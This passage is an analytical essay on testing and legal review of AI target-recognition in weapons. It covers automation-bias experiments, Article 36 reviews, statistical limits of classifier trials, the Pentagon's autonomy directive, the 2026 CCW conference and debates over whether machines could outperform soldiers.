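The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, but this probably overstates their aversion to AI advice. The total of 516 trials is about what we would expect if every easier aircraft with AI advice were counted, so the 44% seems to include trials in which cadets were right the first time and had nothing to change.

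Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when told that testing was still under way (8.5% against 4.6%). This is sensible, but it means an army that exaggerates how well it has tested a classifier also weakens the human check on it.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky, who ran the experiment with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if many civilians might die. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses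 that this is one study with clear limits.

This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically defer to machines, but weaker evidence that they catch wrong labels, because soldiers who are generally reluctant to approve strikes will spare lawful targets as well as civilians. Participants in an experiment also know they are being studied, and they have not been approving targets for twelve hours.

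#### The seconds available

How long people take to check a system's suggestions is disputed. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes *Black Box Warfare* on reports that many Israeli operators approved suggestions from Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, that threshold mattered more than how quickly operators approved suggestions.

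Having many targets can lead analysts to shorten their checks even if nobody orders them to. In Shereshevsky's illustration, people find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 a day. Checking each of the 50 for an hour would take 50 working hours a day, while 20 seconds each would take about 17 minutes. An army with a few analysts would have to leave most of the targets alone or check them quickly.

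Sparrow points out that a weapon that has to contact a human operator loses two of the main military advantages of autonomy, speed and the ability to work where communications are unreliable. The safe default when the link is lost is to hold fire, so an enemy could keep the weapon from firing by jamming the link.

#### What the person can see

Suppose software labels one civilian bus in 50 as an enemy vehicle, and operators approve one wrong label in 10. If these mistakes were independent, the weapon would attack one bus in 500. They probably aren't, because an operator looking at the same blurred image may make the same mistake.

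The missed hospital is a harder case because an operator who receives a close-up of the convoy can correctly confirm "enemy convoy" while the hospital lies outside the picture. Kahn and colleagues could not test this kind of error, in which people fail to act because the system raised no alert. To catch the hospital, operators would need a source the classifier doesn't use, such as a current map, a second camera or a call to someone on the ground, and enough time to consult it.

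An army can combine these remedies, for example by limiting the area, holding fire on unknowns and sending doubtful cases to a person.

| Remedy | Error it reduces | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Three-valued logic | Attacks where the system has not searched | That a search which finds nothing is right |
| Abstention | Attacks based on doubtful labels | That conditions match those in calibration |
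| Another look | Errors caused by distance, angle or a hidden view | That the new view removes the cause |
| Limits on targets, places and times | False positives where civilians are common | That the area is as empty as people believe |
| Checked mission orders | Contradictory orders and missing checkpoints | That the robot can recognise a coming breach |
| Human confirmation | Wrong labels that a person can spot | That the person has time and independent information |

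## Weapons legal review and testing of learned target recognition

All of these remedies depend on knowing how often a weapon's labels are right. States have an occasion to find this out before they use the weapon, because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

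### What a review asks and who carries it out

Reviewers are usually lawyers working for a defence ministry. They ask whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, as one does for lasers designed to blind. They also ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its expected use, so a rifle passes even though somebody could fire it into a crowd. Because Article 36 covers weapons that would be prohibited in "some" circumstances as well as "all", a reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions, for example only for use at sea.

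Few states are known to hold such reviews. *Autonomous Weapon Systems under International Law* (Akkus, 2020) describes the procedures of eight: Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Belgium and Germany also have review bodies, but 175 states have ratified the Protocol. Others may review their weapons in private, since Article 36 does not require a state to publish its findings or disclose that it has made them.

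The United States, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, began reviewing weapons in 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol. Military lawyers conduct the reviews under Pentagon rules. In Britain, which is a party, military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the defence ministry's think tank, conduct them. They review a weapon at several points during procurement, so they can object while the design can still change. Neither country routinely publishes its reviews.

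It is not always obvious what counts as the weapon. Akkus argues that a fully autonomous system is not strictly a weapon and is closer to a "robot combatant". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system, alongside the drone that delivers the explosive. On that view, an army that installs new recognition software on an old drone has a new weapon to review. This seems right for Article 36, because the old drone's record is no evidence of how the new software will label objects.

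### Why a classifier is harder to review than a shell

A lawyer reviewing an artillery shell needs to know how widely the shells scatter. Engineers measure this on a test range, and the shells scatter in much the same way in another country, after allowing for wind and worn barrels.

A classifier's error rate carries over to new settings much less reliably, as Shaya's results for new scenes showed. The reviewer therefore needs error rates for the places, seasons and populations where the army means to use the weapon. The army may not know these conditions when it buys the weapon, and ten years later it may use a weapon bought for a desert war in a town.

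The reviewer also needs separate rates for false positives and missed protected objects, because a manufacturer's overall accuracy figure combines these errors with harmless ones, such as mistaking one type of tank for another.

When software needs constant updating, as in Ukraine, a legal review of the January version may not describe the one flown in June. Retraining can change only the network's millions of weights and leave the code as it was. Reviewers cannot tell from the weights whether the new version still recognises ambulances, so it has to be tested again.

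### How many trials a reviewer needs

Suppose a classifier mislabels civilian vehicles as lawful targets at an unknown rate, p. Testers show it n civilian vehicles, each chosen independently from the kinds it will meet in use. The chance that it makes no mistake is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest error rate that a clean test leaves plausible, the testers look for the p at which a clean test would still happen 5% of the time:

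(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. A clean test of 300 trials supports a claim that the rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim of less than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, and more if the classifier makes any mistakes:

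| Mistakes found | Trials needed to support "below 1%" | Trials needed to support "below 1 in 10,000" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 780 | 78,000 |

After n trials without an error, the army still cannot rule out an error rate that would mislabel, on average, three of the next n civilian vehicles its weapons encounter. If it expects 100,000 such encounters in a campaign and wants to be confident that the average number of wrong labels is below one, it needs 300,000 trials without an error.

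The figure also applies only to the class that the testers counted. If a test of 30,000 vehicles produced no errors and 2% of the vehicles were buses, the test included 600 buses, and the upper bound on the error rate for buses is 0.5%.

A poor classifier can pass a test by luck. One that mislabels 1 vehicle in 200 has a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake. If a contractor submits 20 versions, each with a true error rate of 1% and each tested on 300 fresh vehicles, there is a 63% chance that at least one will make no mistakes. A reviewer who learns only that version 14 passed will overestimate its reliability, so the record of failed versions matters as much as the clean result.

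### Why field trials fall short of the formula

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but field trials rarely are. For example, 30,000 images might come from 300 flights that each recorded 100 images of one vehicle in one place and one light, so the results within each flight would tend to be similar.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction. If each group contains m trials, and ρ measures how strongly the errors within a group go together (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), the test is worth roughly this many independent trials:

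n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With m = 100 and ρ = 0.5, the 30,000 images are equivalent to about 594 independent trials, so the upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. The testers cannot measure ρ from a test with no errors, because they cannot see whether errors cluster. They have to assume a value or estimate it from a worse classifier.

Using only one image per flight would restore independence, but if each trial took ten minutes to set up, a team working eight hours a day would need 625 days to complete 30,000 trials. By then, engineers would have replaced the software several times.

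Field trials are also seldom representative. A test range has only the vehicles its owner could obtain, and safety officers will not let real civilians walk across it. A small gap in coverage can matter more than the number of trials. Suppose the weapon makes no errors in 30,000 independent trials, but 1 in 100 of the civilian vehicles it meets in the war is of a kind that the range lacked. The trials put no limit on the error rate for that kind, which could be 100%. The upper bound on the overall error rate is then slightly above 1%, about what 300 representative trials without an error would have supported.

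An error rate estimated from a random sample of approaching people also doesn't account for an enemy who looks for the classifier's weak point, as the Marines did when they hid under a cardboard box. If a team of testers tries for a week to fool a weapon and fails, the army knows only that this team could not do it in a week, and no formula converts that result into an error rate.

### What simulation can add

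A simulator can show the classifier 30,000 scenes overnight, including ones that testers can't safely stage, such as a crowd running from an explosion. Testers can also vary one condition at a time to find where the classifier starts to mislabel scenes. Arkin and colleagues plan to test mission variants this way.

But a simulated trial tests the classifier on rendered images, so the army also has to know how well those match reality. It could recreate 300 field trials in the simulator and compare the labels. A wrong label in the field must either be wrong in the simulator too or be an error that the simulator failed to reproduce, so:

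P(wrong in the field) ≤ P(wrong in the simulator) + P(wrong only in the field)

The 30,000 simulated trials can reduce the first term on the right to 1 in 10,000. The second term depends on the 300 paired trials. If none of them shows an error that the simulator missed, the rule of three bounds that term at 1%. The total is then about 1%, no better than the 300 field trials would have supported without a simulator.

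Testers can learn somewhat more from each pair by comparing the classifier's scores instead of only its labels, but then they have to assume something about how rare extreme scores are, which is what they are trying to find out. Simulation is better at finding errors than at showing that they are rare. If it shows that labels are wrong at low sun angles, engineers can concentrate field trials on those conditions.

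Simulated results can also be too gloomy, as with Hartnett and colleagues' adversarial patches, which worked in pasted images but not in the desert.

### The Pentagon's directive

The United States conducts a policy review in addition to its legal review. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), which replaced a 2012 version, requires rigorous testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get input from its operator.

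According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, the directive's 2012 version required testing to "ensure" all this, and the new wording is softer. The new wording is also more accurate, since no finite number of trials can ensure anything. But the directive does not say how much confidence is sufficient. It gives no figures for minimum risk and reliability thresholds, and instead assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee their development.

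Most new autonomous weapons also need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must agree before fielding. The Pentagon's general counsel coordinates on the legal review of these weapons.

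The exemptions from senior approval are broad. They cover human-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against fast or massed attacks by targeting equipment rather than people. A new version of the Patriot would probably qualify, although an earlier version shot down two friendly aircraft. Exempt weapons must still be tested.

#### When a retrained weapon needs a new review

Under the directive, any change after initial operational testing requires more testing. A new senior review is necessary only if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those the officials approved.

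This list covers most of the changes that make a classifier's old error rate out of date. Moving a weapon from desert to city changes its environment, and an enemy who starts painting zebra stripes on trucks introduces a new countermeasure. But someone has to decide which changes are substantial. Training the network on a thousand new pictures of striped trucks would not change its design, targets or mission, yet it could make the network more likely to flag a civilian truck with a striped tarpaulin.

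An army could deal with part of this by keeping a sealed set of test images that engineers never train on, and testing every new version on it. If the new version made no mistakes on the civilian vehicles in the set, the old statistical claim would still hold for those conditions. But the set would become a little less independent of the network each time engineers adjusted the network in response to a result, so the army would eventually need a new set.

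#### Waivers, and whether anyone has used the process

Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that senior officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The outlet wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the power to kill, or that officials had granted waivers. The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on such waivers among the most important AI provisions in the defence act for fiscal 2026.

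#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The directive gives much of the checking to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the programmes that build the weapons. The office oversees standards for realistic testing, approves the test plans of major programmes, and judges whether the weapons under its oversight have met the standards. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Its duties under the directive remained, so fewer people now had to judge weapons that need more trials than older ones.

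On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that to keep pace with the technology. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid rewrite if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. The update was still pending on 24 July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should contain. The deadline fell in early September, but no new version appears to have become public by the start of December, so the 2023 text is the latest one outsiders can check.

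Congress may set its own limits. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Arms Control Today).

There is a good case for an annual review, because a 2023 policy predates much of the software now flying in Ukraine. The worry about speed is also reasonable. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cheap unmanned weapons in quantity. More weapons mean more encounters with civilians, so more trials are needed to support the same claim about total harm.

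### Whether reviews are enough

The United States holds that existing law, which states apply through reviews and training of this kind, is adequate. In a paper for a November 2026 conference in Geneva, it argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. It preferred a non-binding document, which states could put into practice at once and revise as technology changes. Russia has also resisted binding rules.

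There is a good legal argument that Article 36, applied strictly, would keep an unpredictable weapon out of service without any new treaty. The Protocol already forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a military objective, and a reviewer who does not know how often a classifier mislabels buses where the weapon will be used cannot honestly conclude that the weapon is lawful there.

The ICRC considers legal reviews necessary but insufficient. It wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. One argument for this view is that each state reviews its own weapons in private. One state might approve a classifier after 300 trials on a sunny range while another required 30,000, and outsiders would not know that the standards differed. Most parties to the Protocol are not known to hold reviews at all.

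The case for the proposed ban on targeting people depends less on test results. The ICRC objects to such targeting on ethical as well as legal grounds, and better accuracy would not resolve the ethical objection. Testing would also do little to resolve the legal objection, because test images rarely show who is a civilian.

The ICRC seems right that secret national reviews cannot reassure anyone else. A treaty would not fix this unless it required states to disclose how they test. It would also bind only those that joined, and several of the countries with the most advanced weapons have shown no sign of wanting to.

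### The November 2026 conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that regulates particular weapons through separate protocols. Its review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a new protocol. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had just voted 163 to 5 to urge the conference to move to negotiations, with the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea against. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

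The CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut back during the last night. The planned "protocol" became an "instrument". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by 3:30 on the Saturday morning. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

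The Japanese news site behind 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) compares the outcome with the main proposals:

| | What experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Draft mandate in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
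| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The outcome of the conference is a small step. The experts previously had to list elements for a document, and they now have to write one and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, calling it "a significant step forward".

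The conference also endorsed the elements that the experts had agreed in September, some of which bear directly on perception. States should place suitable limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and make it possible to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. They should take measures against bias in data and AI models, and against automation bias. People remain responsible for what the weapon does. According to 日本時事新聞, the elements set no error rate or minimum number of trials, and a ban on unpredictable weapons was dropped from the final text despite wide support.

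The limits on target, time and area may help with testing more than they appear to. To approve a weapon for any war, a reviewer needs error rates for every environment where it might be used. If the weapon may attack only tanks, for one hour, in a valley that the army can photograph beforehand, a few hundred well-chosen trials could be informative. But the elements leave each state to decide what limits are suitable.

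The experts next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027. The Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027, before the experts' report is due.

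## Whether doing better than soldiers would be enough

A test can show that a weapon mislabels 1 civilian in 1,000, but someone still has to decide whether that is good enough. Arkin would compare the weapon with the soldiers who would otherwise do the fighting. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he writes that he does not expect robots to be perfectly ethical in battle, but is "convinced" that they can behave more ethically than soldiers.

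### Arkin's evidence about soldiers

He gives six reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure who someone is. It may have better sensors, such as radar that works through walls, and it can combine information from more sources before firing. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It need not distort new information to fit earlier assumptions, as the crew of the Vincennes may have done. A robot working beside soldiers could also report crimes, and its presence might deter some.

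His evidence about soldiers comes mainly from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq:

| Finding | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

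About 10% of the two groups admitted unnecessarily hitting or kicking a noncombatant or damaging Iraqi property. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Across both groups, 17% thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents.

The survey is good evidence that soldiers often fall short of the law, and that anger is part of the reason. But it measured attitudes and deliberate mistreatment, not how often soldiers mistake a civilian for a fighter. It supports the claim that a robot would behave better than soldiers once it had correctly told civilians from fighters, which is the part of the problem the governor's rules already handle.

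Arkin also lists 12 reasons why people kill civilians in war, taken from the writer Hugo Slim. Only one is error or accident. Several others, such as the belief that killing civilians will help win the war, can be a commander's policy, and that commander would also draw the robot's kill zones and write its obligations. *Crimes of Dispassion* adds that systematic violence has been a feature of colonial wars, ethnic cleansing and genocide, so removing anger from the killing is only a partial safeguard.

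### Shooting the wrong people

Soldiers also misidentify people without any ill will, as in most of the incidents of civilian harm that Devitt and colleagues cite.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case from August 2009, when Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. They were 20 hours into a firefight, and intercepted radio calls indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, watching through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position. Two Rangers were wounded, one of them by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

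Ramos thinks AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still concludes that AI should inform but never make the decision to kill, at least in close combat on the ground. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. But a child crouching beside a city street could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he thinks AI cannot judge which, however much data it has.

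His story supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. An experienced leader with good information exercised the judgement Ramos wants to preserve, and he got it wrong. The mistake also had little to do with reading a stranger's intentions, because he was wrong about who was on that part of the ridge. The three reports may not have been independent, since snipers who expect an approaching enemy are more likely to take any movement for one. But a governor that received the assertion "enemy position" from the same sources would have had no reason to hold fire.

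### Somalia before and after Project Maven

There is little evidence of what happens to civilians when an army adopts AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) is one attempt to provide some. It examines Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses software to find possible targets in drone video and other data, and reports that Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi wrote the analysis for Airwars, which records civilian harm, and The Intercept also published it.

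Airwars has records of alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. The analysis compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures in the first three rows below, and the last row follows from them:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
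| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and more deaths per strike account for the other 19. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could also be due to chance. If the strikes were independent and the true risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time.

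Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is fair, but the figures do not show that Maven increased harm either, because the Pentagon has not disclosed which strikes used it and the rules for strikes had also changed. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Previously, the United States could target suspected members of the armed group Al Shabab only if they threatened the United States. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that the new directive allowed strikes on anyone deemed a member. Brian Castner of Amnesty International told Democracy Now! that the standard fell from "near" certainty that no civilians would be harmed to "reasonable" certainty.

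In the governor's terms, the second change lowered τ, which would lead to more strikes and more mistakes with or without AI. The change also came nine months before Maven, so the "before" period covers both the old and new rules.

The death counts are uncertain too. When Airwars began covering Somalia, the US command for Africa had admitted only two civilian deaths in more than a decade, while Airwars estimated at least 71 to 139 since 2007. The new analysis gives a minimum of 104 for just four of those years, so Airwars has presumably revised its records or changed what it includes.

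The main limitation for Arkin's argument is that Maven only suggested targets and people chose which to strike. This was also an early version of Maven. Bot Mutiny relays a claim from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* that the first models detected objects with under 30% accuracy in new terrain, though not specifically in Somalia. Today's version is much more widely used. It supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026).

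Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat, a farm labourer on his way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle and people wrongly labelled it a target, an error that the better detection made possible.

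### Ideal soldiers and ideal machines

Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, makes the fullest case for Arkin's standard in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with a soldier who perceives accurately, thinks rationally and controls his emotions, and that no such soldier exists. Real soldiers, he says, cling to their first estimate, look for evidence that confirms it and are too sure of the result, and combat adds exhaustion and fear. Critics also say that machines lack compassion, but Heller replies that compassion does far less good in combat than anger and stress do harm. He considers it only a matter of time before machines follow the law better than soldiers.

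Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, accuse Heller of comparing real people with imaginary machines, and call the belief that machines will outperform soldiers "an article of faith". Heller supports his confidence in object recognition with one company's figure of 94.78% accuracy and another's claim of "nearly 95% certainty" in detecting weapons. The second figure comes from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places like shopping malls and hotels. Schwarz and Renic also point out that researchers lack enough data to train networks to recognise violent acts, which matters for any rule that tells a weapon to hold fire until someone attacks.

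Heller seems right about soldiers, but his critics seem right about his evidence for machines. Software can share some of the biases he lists, such as neglect of base rates and overconfidence, but engineers can measure and correct them if they have data from the place where the weapon will operate. Retraining people is harder. Heller finds that teaching statistical reasoning has worked to some extent for simple tasks, but that researchers have not fully tested it in complex settings.

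### What a better average can hide

Suppose soldiers in a district wrongly shoot 20 of the 10,000 civilians they encounter, with every civilian at equal risk. Drones replace them and wrongly shoot only 10, but all 10 are among the 50 people who carry water on a pole across their shoulders, because the classifier mistakes the pole for a weapon. The average risk has halved, while a water carrier's risk has risen from 1 in 500 to 1 in 5.

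Engineers could correct a classification error in every drone at once, but only after the army notices the pattern, and the people who were shot cannot report it.

Arkin's comparison also concerns errors per encounter or per attack, but the total harm to civilians depends on the number of attacks too. If a weapon halves the deaths per strike and the army strikes three times as often, deaths rise by half. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is a similar one, that by reducing casualties they make it easier for democracies to go to war. He adds that the same is true of most weapons developed in the past century.

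### Is the number of deaths the right standard?

Sparrow agrees that Arkin has shown how badly soldiers behave, but denies that their behaviour sets the standard for machines. If a soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it is no defence that others typically kill three. We expect him not to commit such killings at all, because he could always refrain. Sparrow concludes that fielding a machine we expect to violate the law makes sense only if the eventual number of civilian deaths is all that matters. That is a consequentialist view, which judges acts only by their results, and many people reject it, especially in the ethics of war.

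His example concerns deliberate and negligent killing, while most of the cases at issue here are mistakes. The law does not demand perfection from a soldier who honestly and reasonably misidentifies someone. It is hard to say whether a commander who launches a machine with a known error rate is more like that soldier or a negligent one. Commanders also know that some of their tired and frightened soldiers will shoot the wrong people, and we don't usually call it negligent to send them into combat.

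The comparison with soldiers has a legal basis as well as a consequentialist one, because Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to choose the feasible means that minimise civilian harm. But this applies only to a choice between lawful means. A weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants in a town remains unlawful there even if the available infantry are worse. Doing better than soldiers is therefore a reason to prefer a weapon only if it already meets the law's requirements.

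Some defenders appeal instead to what civilians want. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's argument that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the Pakistani army's more destructive operations. Sparrow replies that this preference is close to coerced, since the choice is between two threats the civilians did nothing to bring about. He is right that this is not consent in the ordinary sense, but the preference still seems relevant to which threat an army should choose if it is going to attack anyway.

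Sparrow's own case for a ban would still apply if the machines made no errors. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that people who kill in war must still treat the enemy as a person, and that this relationship is missing when no human decides whether a particular man should die. Heller answers that a person does decide, by choosing the kinds of target the weapon will attack. Sparrow concedes that his argument is weaker if the robot is only a tool, and then relies on the idea that conventions partly determine what counts as respect.

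### Helping soldiers instead of replacing them

Several of Arkin's six reasons do not require the robot to make the decision. A soldier can use better sensors and software that combines their data, and a machine can monitor soldiers for crimes without being able to fire. A remote operator is in no danger, so he can wait as a robot can. The remaining reasons are emotion and the distortion of evidence. Software that flags contradictions, as Ramos suggests, might reduce the distortion.

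An autonomous weapon should be compared with a soldier who has good AI support, who is probably harder to outperform than a soldier alone. Deveraux (2026), in a US Army War College monograph, wants policy to define appropriate human judgement throughout the process of engaging a target, instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

This alternative has its own problems. Automation bias can weaken the human check, and Schwarz and Renic cite an account of Maven in which people sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour. If jamming cuts the link, there may be no operator to help. Heller also rejects the demand for meaningful human control over each weapon and prefers "meaningful human certification", which, as the name suggests, puts the human check at the point of approving the weapon. Deptula, in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous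 Weapons*, defends the weapons on the condition that experienced operators who know the law use them.

### A comparison that would test Arkin's claim

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of soldiers and autonomous weapons on the same battlefield scenes. Researchers could run one using recordings of missions in which investigators later established who everyone was, and scenes staged with actors. They would need to test soldiers alone, soldiers with AI support, and the AI alone.

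In one round, all three would receive the same images, intelligence reports and time, which would test recognition. In another, each would have its usual equipment, so a soldier on the ground might question someone and a drone might use its thermal camera. The second round matters more to an army choosing between them, but without the first, researchers could not tell whether the winner had better judgement or just more information.

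A comparison with soldiers would also have to count each kind of error separately. A machine that never fires makes no false positives, so a fair test would adjust its firing threshold until it attacked the same share of lawful targets as the soldiers did, then compare how many civilians each shot. Failures to recognize hospitals, bystanders and people trying to surrender need separate counts.

Testing the soldiers and the machine on the same scenes makes it easier to detect a difference between them. Suppose that, in 10,000 scenes with civilians, soldiers err in 100 and the machine in 80, including 50 scenes where both err. The comparison then depends on the 50 scenes where only the soldiers err and the 30 where only the machine does. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If they were tested on different scenes, a difference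 at least as large as 100 against 80 would occur by chance about 13% of the time. Testers can also check the 30 scenes where only the machine erred for a pattern like the water carriers.

The researchers would also have to decide whose errors they were counting. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow notes that people chose both the kind of target and the petrol station for the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. If they chose the wrong station, a test would have to count that as a human error.

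The test would leave out some of the conditions Arkin's argument relies on. Researchers can keep volunteer soldiers awake for 20 hours but cannot ethically make them fear for their lives, so the soldiers would probably do better than they do in war. The machine would also have an unfair advantage, because no enemy would be trying to fool it.
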